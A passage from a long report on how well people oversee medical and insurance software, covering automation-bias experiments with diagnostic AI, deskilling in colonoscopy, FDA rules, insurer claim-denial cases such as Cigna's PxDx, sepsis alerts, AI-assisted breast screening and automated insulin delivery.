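A hospital that knew how often the AI in the heart-sound experiment was wrong would stop using it. Researchers in China tested a program with a more realistic error rate. It looks at MRI scans of the knee for tears in the anterior cruciate ligament, a common sports injury. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals each examined 200 scans twice, once with the AI and once without it, in random order and two weeks apart. The researchers had shown them some of the AI's mistakes and warned them not to rely on it completely, especially when its stated confidence was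 low.

The clinicians' accuracy rose from 87.2% without the AI to 96.4% with it. The AI's own diagnoses were right in about 91% of cases, so the clinicians and the AI together did better than either alone.

The researchers compared each clinician's two diagnoses of the same scan, which gave them 8,000 pairs. In 833 pairs, the clinician was wrong without the AI but right after seeing its correct diagnosis. In 132, the clinician was right without the AI but wrong after seeing its incorrect diagnosis. The researchers attributed these 132 mistakes to automation bias, which made up 45.5% of the 290 mistakes clinicians made with the AI.

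That percentage makes the result sound worse than it was, because few mistakes remained. The AI corrected more than six errors for every one it seemed to cause. A better measure of the clinicians' oversight comes from the roughly 560 pairs in which the AI was wrong and the clinician had been right without it. Clinicians followed the AI's wrong advice in 132 of these, or 24%.

Even 24% may be too high, because people sometimes change their minds about a difficult scan for reasons unrelated to the AI. In about 60 pairs, the clinician went from a wrong diagnosis to the right one even though the AI's diagnosis was wrong. Some of the changes from right to wrong may also have been unrelated to the AI.

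The clinicians did not realise that the AI had misled them. The researchers interviewed 20 of them afterwards, and all 20 denied being misled. A hospital that asks its doctors whether they rely too much on an AI may therefore learn very little.

When the AI's prediction was uncertain, with an estimated chance of a tear between about 5% and 53%, the clinicians were less accurate with its help than without it. The researchers proposed hiding its diagnosis in the range where it misled clinicians more often than it corrected them. They estimated that this would reduce automation bias by 41.7%, but they used the same 200 scans to choose the range and to calculate the benefit, so the real reduction may be smaller. Clinicians might learn that a missing diagnosis means a difficult case, which could make them look more carefully.

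Orthopaedic doctors who did not specialise in sports injuries gained the most. Their accuracy rose from 79.0% to 95.5%, and their average time per scan fell from 16 to 9 seconds. The sports specialists' accuracy rose only from 96.5% to 98.2%, and they were not significantly faster. The people who benefit most from an AI's correct advice may also be the least able to recognise its mistakes.

### Do training, experience and explanations help?

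Hospitals often respond to automation bias by training staff. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

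NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* compares physicians who had error-free recommendations with physicians whose recommendations contained planted errors. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The error-free group averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the other group averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other.

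These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the planted errors had no effect on the other three, the adjusted gap on the faulty cases was about 28 points. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether faulty advice was worse than no advice. It also had no untrained group. The course may have reduced the effect of faulty advice, but it did not come close to eliminating it.

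A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested whether warnings work better. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, plus a traffic light and a score rating its accuracy on each case. That half scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

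Three language models from different developers produced the ratings. They are well placed to spot an error that a researcher inserted by hand, because they had no part in making it. They may be worse at spotting errors ChatGPT makes on its own if they tend to make the same ones, and the doctor could then see a green light next to a wrong diagnosis.

Experience gives clinicians some protection against wrong AI advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. The researchers chose a suggested rating for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

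| Radiologists | Mammograms rated correctly after a correct suggestion | After a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists did not rate these mammograms without advice, so part of the difference between the columns is the benefit of correct advice. A wrong rating does not always mean a missed cancer, since the scale has several categories. Still, the most experienced radiologists gave a wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites earlier research, from 2004, in which experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong computer advice on mammograms in 33% to 48% of cases.

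Schlicker and colleagues, in contrast, found that experience made no difference to the results. Their experiment included only 11 experienced doctors, from various specialties, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Experience in a specialty such as anaesthesia may also do little to help a doctor recognise a heart murmur.

Explanations helped less than many regulators had hoped. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a 2023 study in which Jabbour and colleagues asked clinicians in 13 US states to diagnose hospital patients from nine written cases. Some cases came with predictions from a deliberately biased AI model. A model can become biased if, for example, it learns from records in which doctors consistently underdiagnosed women (Axios, *AI guardrails can fall short in health care*, 2023).

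AuntMinnie reports that the biased model lowered the clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 percentage points, or by about nine when it came with an explanation. The explanations were based on the same image, so they gave the clinicians no separate evidence to check the prediction against. The standard model with explanations raised accuracy by more than four points. If these figures held elsewhere, AI advice with explanations would improve average accuracy as long as fewer than about three in ten predictions were biased. But one group of patients might suffer most of the errors, so a higher average would not make the model acceptable.

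### From the laboratory to the clinic

Wrong advice was more common in most of these experiments than it would be from a system that a hospital had tested properly. They also compared the effects of wrong advice with different things:

| Experiment | How much of the advice was wrong | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Heart sounds | 10% at first, 100% at the end | For half the participants, their own first answers |
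| Knee scans | About 9% | The same clinicians without the AI |
| Written cases with ChatGPT-4o | 50% in one group, none in the other | Physicians with error-free advice |
| Mammograms | 30% after the first ten | The same radiologists with correct advice |

High AI error rates in experiments make the harm look larger than it would be in practice. In the knee experiment, the AI misled clinicians in about 17 of every 1,000 diagnoses. If the AI had been wrong in 2% of cases instead of 9%, and clinicians had followed the same share of its wrong advice, it would have misled them in about four. However, people check less when errors are rare, so the clinicians might have followed a larger share.

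Other differences between an experiment and a clinic could also make doctors better or worse at catching the AI's mistakes in practice. A doctor listening to a recording cannot talk to the patient, repeat the examination or look at earlier scans, any of which might expose a mistake. But the participants in the heart-sound experiment sat in a quiet room and could replay each recording as often as they liked, while many doctors have to work faster and with more interruptions.

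Trials with real patients show that AI can help doctors find growths in the bowel. During a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI marks possible growths on the screen. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reports a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they did not.

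Colonoscopy suits this kind of help because the endoscopist can usually check a false alarm, such as a marked fold of healthy tissue, by taking a closer look for a few seconds. She can't do this for an adenoma that neither she nor the AI has seen. Finding more adenomas should prevent some cancers, but the trials do not show how many, so the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against the technology in 2025. At Zhou's hospital, a three-month trial found no significant benefit, and the endoscopy unit stopped using the system.

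AI may also help doctors recognise heart disease by sound, the task on which the failing AI did so much damage. HealthDay's *AI-Enabled Stethoscope Detects More Valvular Heart Disease Cases* (2026) describes a study of 357 patients aged 50 and over, in which an AI stethoscope detected 92.3% of significant heart valve disease, compared with 46.2% for the usual examination. But Medicine Today's *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* notes that only 13 patients had disease that could be heard. The percentages therefore probably represent 12 patients and six. Several of the researchers were current or former employees of the stethoscope's maker. Trained coordinators, not doctors, used the AI stethoscope, so the study provides little evidence about whether doctors would notice the AI's mistakes.

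The benefits of language models are less consistent. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. The physicians apparently left much of the model's good advice unused, which is the opposite of automation bias. A later trial found a modest improvement.

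*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who did not, to look for signs that the first group had adopted its assessments. The two sets of notes were barely distinguishable, and the diagnoses, tests and treatment plans showed no significant difference. This is some evidence that doctors do not simply copy an AI in everyday work. But a comparison of averages could miss a few patients whose doctors followed a wrong suggestion, and those patients matter most for oversight.

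### When endoscopists work without the AI

Even if doctors catch an AI's errors today, years of relying on AI may leave them less able to work without it, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators. The best-known evidence of such deskilling in medicine is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025).

In late 2021, four centres in Poland began using AI to find growths in the bowel as part of a larger trial. The system switched on automatically on some days and off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in about the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months afterwards. The 19 endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648).

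The fall of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance alone, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the centres did not randomise which months had AI, so other changes that winter could have contributed.

The endoscopists may have missed more adenomas because they were busier and had less time for each patient. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who warns against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. The study counted 795 colonoscopies before AI was introduced and 1,382 afterwards, including those with AI. The second figure would be higher still, but the researchers excluded the first 100 at each centre to let endoscopists get used to the system.

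Zhou points out that the study did not report withdrawal time, the time an endoscopist takes to draw the camera back through the bowel while searching for growths. Knowing it would help to test this explanation. The two groups of patients also differed in ways that adjustment may not have fully corrected. The later patients were slightly younger and more often men, and the records did not give the reason for the examination for 37% of all patients.

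The fall also did not appear in every measure. The endoscopists found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before, and cancer in eight patients afterwards compared with six before. These numbers are small and do not rule out harm, but they don't suggest that the endoscopists were missing more of the most dangerous growths.

Even if AI did cause the decline, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. They had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Three months seems a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may instead have got used to the AI directing their eyes and searched less thoroughly when it was off. Zhou mentions another study in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance when they used such a system. If the problem was a change of habit, a reminder or a few weeks without AI might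 fix it, whereas a lost skill would require retraining.

By contrast, the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a study by Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring sign for AI-assisted colonoscopy. To settle the question, researchers could give AI to a randomly chosen half of a large group of endoscopists for a year, then have everyone work without it on similar patients. They would need to record withdrawal times and retest the endoscopists some months later to see whether any loss of skill lasted.

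### What the FDA expects a doctor to be able to check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve an AI's output before anyone acts on it, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). The FDA also considers whether clinicians can review the software's recommendations when deciding whether to regulate it as a medical device.

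Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises health professionals is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- it does not analyse medical images or signals
- it displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines
- it supports a professional's decision or makes recommendations about it
- it lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

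The programs for heart sounds, knee scans and colonoscopies fail the first condition, so they count as devices no matter how well they explain their results. The other conditions matter for software such as a program that reads a patient's notes and suggests a diagnosis.

The FDA explained how it applies the law in guidance published in September 2022. It said that software for time-critical decisions, such as a sepsis alarm, counts as a device because professionals have too little time to consider other information and are more prone to automation bias. For software it doesn't regulate, the FDA recommended a plain-language account of how the software works, what data its developers used and how well it performed in tests. It also recommended telling the professional when a patient's data are missing or unusual, as with the missing blood test in the earlier hospital example.

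In 2022, the FDA also treated software as a device if it gave one specific diagnosis or treatment instead of a list of options, partly because it thought people were more likely to accept a single answer without question. In January 2026, it said it would not enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software recommends only that option, provided the software meets the other conditions. This change does not cover time-critical decisions, and the professional must still be able to review the basis for the recommendation.

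The change spares developers from adding poor alternatives just to make a list, but it relies more on the doctor's review. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had the facts of each case, an average of 12.5 minutes per case and training in how to question a language model, yet planted errors still lowered their scores considerably. A rule that gives doctors the chance to review a recommendation therefore does not ensure that they will find its errors. None of these experiments tested whether a list of options would have helped.

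## Where can a human intervene when AI handles patients and claims in bulk?

An insurer that handles thousands of claims a day, or a hospital whose software monitors every patient, has too few clinicians to study each case for several minutes. Somebody has to decide which cases a person reviews and for how long, and that decision can matter more than the reviewer's skill at spotting errors.

### Cigna: 1.2 seconds per refusal

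US health insurers can refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary, but many states require a doctor to review the claim first. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how the insurer Cigna handled some of these refusals. Its PxDx system (short for procedure-to-diagnosis) checks the diagnosis on a bill against a list of those for which Cigna accepts the test or treatment. If the diagnosis isn't on the list, the system marks the claim for refusal, and a Cigna doctor signs off on a whole batch at once. This check does not require machine learning, and Cigna (2025) denies in a court filing that PxDx is even an "algorithm".

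According to internal records the reporters saw, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to 100 hours of work, compared with 10,000 hours at two minutes per claim.

Cigna's estimates help explain why nobody read the files. In 2014, the company considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected to refuse 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid and to save about $2.4 million, or $135 per refusal. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary refusal, in which a nurse and then a doctor look at the claim, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. Paying for the test would therefore have been cheaper than refusing it after a proper review.

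At 1.2 seconds per claim, the doctors did not examine claims individually, but the list may still have been right about most of them. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, received a $350 bill after Cigna refused to pay for a vitamin D test that had found a deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent doctor then read the records and overturned the decision, seven months after the test. Few patients get that far, and Cigna expected only 5% to appeal.

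Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it built the system to pay for routine screenings faster, and that because the review comes after treatment, no patient is denied care. However, a patient who has just paid an unexpected $350 bill may put off the next test.

### Why a signature can replace a review

A rule that a doctor must make the decision doesn't specify what the doctor has to read first. A doctor can therefore satisfy its wording by signing a list of 50 refusals. She has the authority to reject any of them, but the list doesn't give her the information she would need to judge whether she should.

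Cigna's health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because its doctors control the PxDx algorithm, but a federal judge rejected that argument in March 2025. He wrote that Cigna's reading of the plans would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

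This ruling, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), decided whether the lawsuit could continue, not whether Cigna had broken the law. The judge also found that the claims of three of the six plaintiffs had not gone through PxDx. On 30 October 2026, the remaining plaintiffs asked to represent a class of three million people, according to Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026). A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

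The California Legislature has tried to close this gap with *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), which forbids AI and other software to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. State law already reserved such refusals for doctors and other qualified professionals, and the new law also requires them to consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the individual circumstances. Software may still approve a request by itself, which makes sense because a wrongful approval costs the insurer money but does not leave the patient without care.

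The law firm Reed Smith (2024) calls the law, which took effect in January 2025, "both prescriptive and vague". The law's section on health plans sets a maximum time for a decision, usually five business days, or 72 hours in urgent cases, but no minimum time for the review. An insurer's doctor who opens each file for ten seconds might claim to have considered it. The treating doctor can test that claim, because the insurer must give her the name and direct telephone number of the person responsible for the refusal. A regulator could also compare the refusals with a log of which files the insurer's doctors opened and for how long.

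### UnitedHealth: a forecast of when care should end

The dispute over nH Predict, a program from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, is about whether the software makes coverage decisions or only informs them. The program estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital by comparing them with about six million earlier patients. The family of Gene Lokken, the lead plaintiff, says UnitedHealth stopped paying for the 91-year-old's rehabilitation after about 19 days because of the program. The family then paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died.

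Optum, UnitedHealth's health services business, says the program guides staff, families and care providers but does not make coverage decisions, according to *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, from Becker's. But staff could have treated its forecast as a decision if their managers expected them to. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* cites an investigation by the news site STAT, which reported that managers set a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the program's forecast, or less than five hours for a 20-day stay. If that goal applied to each patient, it left almost no room for a doctor's judgement, though if it applied to an average over many patients, staff could extend some stays by shortening others.

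The complaint in the UnitedHealth lawsuit over nH Predict alleges that about 90% of appealed refusals were overturned, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article on HEALTH CARE un-covered, a blog critical of insurers, traces the 90% error rate repeated in many online posts to this allegation. At those rates, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody knows how many of the other 9,980 refusals were wrong. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high an estimate for all refusals, but some patients with equally strong cases are too ill to appeal.

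Neither lawsuit has reached trial, so most of the central claims remain untested:

| Claim | Where it comes from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each refusal | Internal records seen by reporters | Cigna disputes the account of its process |
| Three of the plaintiffs' claims did not go through PxDx | The court in California | Finding, based on evidence from Cigna that the plaintiffs did not rebut |
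| UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors | The plaintiffs | Allegation, which UnitedHealth denies |
| About 90% of appealed nH Predict refusals were overturned | The plaintiffs | Allegation |
| UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after hospital more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict | A US Senate investigation | Finding, but it does not show how many refusals were wrong or that the program caused the rise |

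The surviving claims in the UnitedHealth case concern the company's promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires the company to hand over documents on how it developed and used nH Predict, how it evaluated and paid the relevant staff, and what its internal AI review board did. The judge did not decide whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until the end of 2026 to request class-action status, and the case should be ready for trial in December 2027.

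A patient in a nursing facility or a relative can appeal between the notice that payment will end and the day it ends, which may be only two days later. The treating doctor can also explain during that time why the patient is not ready to go home. An insurer could intervene earlier by having a doctor examine every case in which the treating doctor disagrees with the AI's forecast. A lawsuit that takes four years to reach trial is far too slow to help the patient.

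### Medicare's trial of AI review

Traditional Medicare, the US government's insurance mainly for people over 65, has rarely required approval before treatment. In January 2026, it began a six-year trial called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies use AI to assess requests for approval of selected services that Medicare considers prone to waste or fraud. The digital rights group EFF notes that a qualified clinician must review every refusal, but that little is known about the AI systems. EFF has sued for records about them.

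The companies receive a percentage of the savings from their reviews, according to LexBlog. If a company's share were 10%, it would earn $600, before any adjustments, for refusing a $6,000 procedure and nothing for approving it, while a careful review by a clinician would cost it money either way. The companies must also answer requests sent through their own portals within 72 hours, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. A clinician with hundreds of requests may have little time for each.

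The provider can resubmit a refused request with more evidence. But it can formally appeal only after performing the service and submitting a claim (DLA Piper, 2026). If neither the patient nor the provider can risk the cost, there will be no treatment and no appeal, and the refusal will look uncontested in the statistics.

Medicare can still change how it pays the companies, or publish how often clinicians overrule the AI. Congress can end the WISeR trial. GAO, Congress's audit office, concluded that the notice creating WISeR is a rule that had to be submitted to Congress. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* describes the resulting effort to repeal WISeR.

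### Sepsis alerts and the supply of attention

A sepsis warning system recalculates each patient's risk as new measurements such as heart rate, temperature and blood test results enter the hospital's records. When the risk passes a threshold, the system alerts a nurse or doctor, who examines the patient and decides whether to order tests, fluids or antibiotics. The system can't start treatment itself, so an alert helps the patient only if a clinician responds to it.

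Most alerts are false even if the system is fairly accurate, because most patients do not have sepsis. Suppose 200 of 10,000 patients develop it. The table compares two thresholds:

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sepsis cases that trigger an alert | 80% | 90% |
| Share of other patients who trigger an alert | 10% | 20% |
| True alerts | 160 | 180 |
| False alerts | 980 | 1,960 |
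| Chance that an alert is true | 14% | 8% |

Lowering the threshold finds 20 more cases but adds 980 false alerts, which would take 163 hours to check at ten minutes each. Suppose clinicians respond promptly to 90% of alerts at the higher threshold, but to only 70% at the lower one because there are so many. Lowering the threshold would then help fewer people, because clinicians would respond promptly to 126 patients with sepsis instead of 144.

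Evidence suggests that clinicians respond less as alerts multiply. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) found that primary care clinicians were about 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received during a patient's visit. These were routine reminders, so the effect may be smaller for an alert about a life-threatening illness.

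A widely used sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems, produced many alerts and still missed most cases. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on more than 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan and found that it would have triggered alerts for 18% of stays while missing 67% of sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Epic has since overhauled the model.

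TREWS, a sepsis alert system, did better at five hospitals. Clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2022). A companion study followed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022). Patients whose alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours had a risk of dying in hospital 3.3 percentage points lower than the other patients, after adjustment for how ill they were.

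The study did not randomise which alerts got a prompt response. Clinicians may have responded faster on well-staffed wards, where patients would have done better anyway, or to patients whose sepsis was easier to recognise and treat. The study is therefore better evidence that prompt responses are associated with survival than that TREWS saved lives.

A randomised trial in Saudi Arabia gives stronger evidence that alerts can help. Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, introduced alerts at different times on 45 wards with about 60,000 patients. With alerts, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower in relative terms. The trial shows that a crude warning can be worth having if staff respond to it. It does not show that AI would do better, because the system used a simple rule based on breathing rate,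 blood pressure and alertness.

The clinician can still change the outcome while the infection is treatable, often a matter of hours. The hospital can do more beforehand by choosing the alert threshold and keeping somebody free to answer the alerts. It should also track how many alerts staff answer in time, since measuring only the software's accuracy would miss a drop in responses.

### Breast screening: a second reader for the riskiest images

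In Sweden, two radiologists normally examine each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could identify which images need two readers. It randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI, which scored each woman's images from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Two radiologists read the images with a score of 10, and one read the rest. The AI also marked suspicious areas in the higher-risk images.

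Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) added the interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Radiologists missed some of these cancers, and others grew after the screening.

| | With AI | Two readers for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
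| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Women called back who did not have cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per woman screened. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The rate of interval cancers is a better test of whether radiologists missed dangerous ones. It was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore supports the claim it was designed to test, that screening with AI is not much worse on this measure, but does not show that it is better.

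The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from moving radiologists' attention to riskier images, because they also saw the AI's scores and marks. A radiologist might look less carefully at an image with a low score, but any such effect was too small to worsen the overall results. The results come from one country, with one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists. They don't show whether radiologists who train with the AI will become as good.

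PxDx and MASAI both used software to sort cases. A claim that PxDx marked for refusal got about a second of a doctor's time, whereas the images that MASAI's software rated most suspicious were read by two radiologists instead of one. At least one radiologist read every woman's images in the trial and could call her back whatever the software's score. If the radiologist missed a tumour, it could next be caught when the woman noticed a symptom or returned for screening.

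The institution running the screening programme can change how many images get a second reader, and it can compare interval cancers from year to year to see whether its choice is working. An insurer has no equivalent record of its wrongful refusals unless someone reviews a sample of the refused claims that patients did not appeal.

### Prescription renewals without a doctor

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. It covers about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions but excludes injections and controlled substances, such as opioid painkillers and stimulants for ADHD. The AI asks about symptoms and other medicines, then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the patient to a doctor.

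Politico reported at the launch that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the AI handled that class alone. This provides human review while the system is new, but 250 cases may be too few to reveal a rare error. If one renewal in 500 is dangerous, there is a 61% chance that the first 250 include none. Doctors would have to review about 1,500 renewals for a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous one, and they would still have to notice the error.

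Doctronic also said that its AI matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, but that is the company's own figure and covers a different task. For renewals, the state would need to know how often doctors disagreed with the AI, and how many patients later had side effects or needed hospital treatment that a doctor's review could have prevented.

Some errors happen because nobody has collected the necessary information. For example, certain blood pressure drugs can raise potassium to dangerous levels in people with failing kidneys. A patient may feel well and answer every question honestly, so only a blood test would show the danger. A doctor might insist on the test before renewing the prescription. The AI could do the same if the pilot's rules required a recent result for those drugs.

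After the AI approves a renewal, the pharmacist can still refuse to dispense it and the patient can ask for a doctor, but both need a reason to suspect a problem. Utah can suspend renewals for one class of drugs or for the whole pilot, based on patterns that neither of them sees.

### Insulin every few minutes

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to control their blood sugar, but too much can cause confusion, seizures or death. In automated insulin delivery, a sensor under the skin typically measures sugar every five minutes, and software adjusts the dose from a pump. That allows up to 288 adjustments a day, many of them while the patient is asleep. Nobody could approve each one, so the patient and clinician set limits and targets beforehand. In most systems, the patient also has to enter meals, because insulin given after sugar starts to rise acts too slowly to keep up.

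Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) tested one such system in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*. The 168 participants used either the automated system or a sensor and pump without automatic control. The share of time their blood sugar was in the target range rose from 61% to 71% with the automated system and stayed at 59% in the comparison group. After adjustment, the difference was about 2.6 hours a day. No one in either group had severe low blood sugar, but one person using the automated system developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids caused by too little insulin.

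The patient cannot take back insulin that the pump has delivered, and that insulin keeps working for several hours. She can counteract it by eating sugar. Suppose her blood sugar is 120 milligrams per decilitre and falling by two a minute. It will reach 70, the usual threshold for low blood sugar, in 25 minutes. If sugar takes 15 minutes to work, she has ten minutes to notice the alarm and find something to eat. The software can stop delivering insulin sooner than that, but it cannot give her sugar.

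If the sensor stops sending readings, many pumps return to a delivery rate that the patient and clinician programmed earlier. This gives the patient time to replace the sensor, unlike a drilling system that switches off and leaves the driller to choose new settings. A blocked tube is harder for the software to handle. The software may respond to rising blood sugar by increasing the dose, but none of the extra insulin reaches the patient. The patient has to notice that the doses aren't working, replace the tube and, if necessary, inject insulin by hand.

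## Which ways of organising oversight work?

An organisation can change how much time a reviewer has, what information she gets, which cases she reviews and what authority she has. Researchers have tested few of these designs in randomised trials, so much of the evidence comes from accidents and laboratory experiments.

| Design | What it changes | Best evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected time and authority to stop | Time and authority | Cases in which oversight failed without them | More staff and some unnecessary stops |
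| Limits set beforehand | Authority of the system | Accident investigations | Some legitimate actions need approval |
| Safe state or delay | Time | Accident investigations | Slower work |
| Sending selected cases to people | Attention | A large randomised trial in breast screening | Nobody sees the system's confident errors |
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Information | Experiments with conflicting results | More effort for the reviewer |
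| Independent second reader | Information | Simulations using people's recorded answers | Up to twice the reviewing time |
| AI that checks the person | Information | A study in 15 Kenyan clinics | Interruptions, and pressure to obey the AI |
| Planted errors | Attention | Use in airport security | Extra cases to review |
| Practice without the system | Skill in using information | Signs of deskilling among doctors | The AI's help during practice |

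### Time and authority to disagree

The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes twelve false assumptions about putting a person in charge of an automated system. They include the beliefs that the system will hand over control when it meets an unusual case, that the overseer is free to overrule it, and that a careful overseer can make up for a defective system.

In Poland, employment offices used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category, but they had too much work and no clear guidance on when to change it, and some local managers discouraged or banned changes. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to check automated debt notices to welfare recipients. Many let the notices through without properly reviewing them, partly because their targets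 rewarded the number of notices.

The EDPS recommends that organisations give reviewers enough time for the judgements they have to make and ensure that they don't fear punishment for an override. After a failure, it wants organisations to investigate the whole process instead of blaming the reviewer. The Polish and Australian cases show that oversight can fail when reviewers lack time and authority, but not how much it improves when they have them. Longer reviews also require more staff. In the earlier staffing example, giving each case two minutes instead of 25 seconds took five reviewers instead of one.

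Giving reviewers authority may do little good if they share their employer's priorities. The EDPS cites a study of 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, some of whom received recommendations from an AI system that either was or wasn't designed to reduce bias. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

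### Limits and delays

A limit set beforehand works even if nobody is paying attention. Citigroup had a block on large baskets in New York, and the same block would have worked in London. But a limit doesn't catch mistakes that fall below it.

Tighter limits catch more mistakes but create more work for reviewers. Suppose a firm sends 50,000 orders a year and a manager must approve any above a set size. If 0.1% of orders exceed the limit, she gets about one a week. If the firm lowers the limit until 2% exceed it, she gets about four every working day and may start approving them without looking closely.

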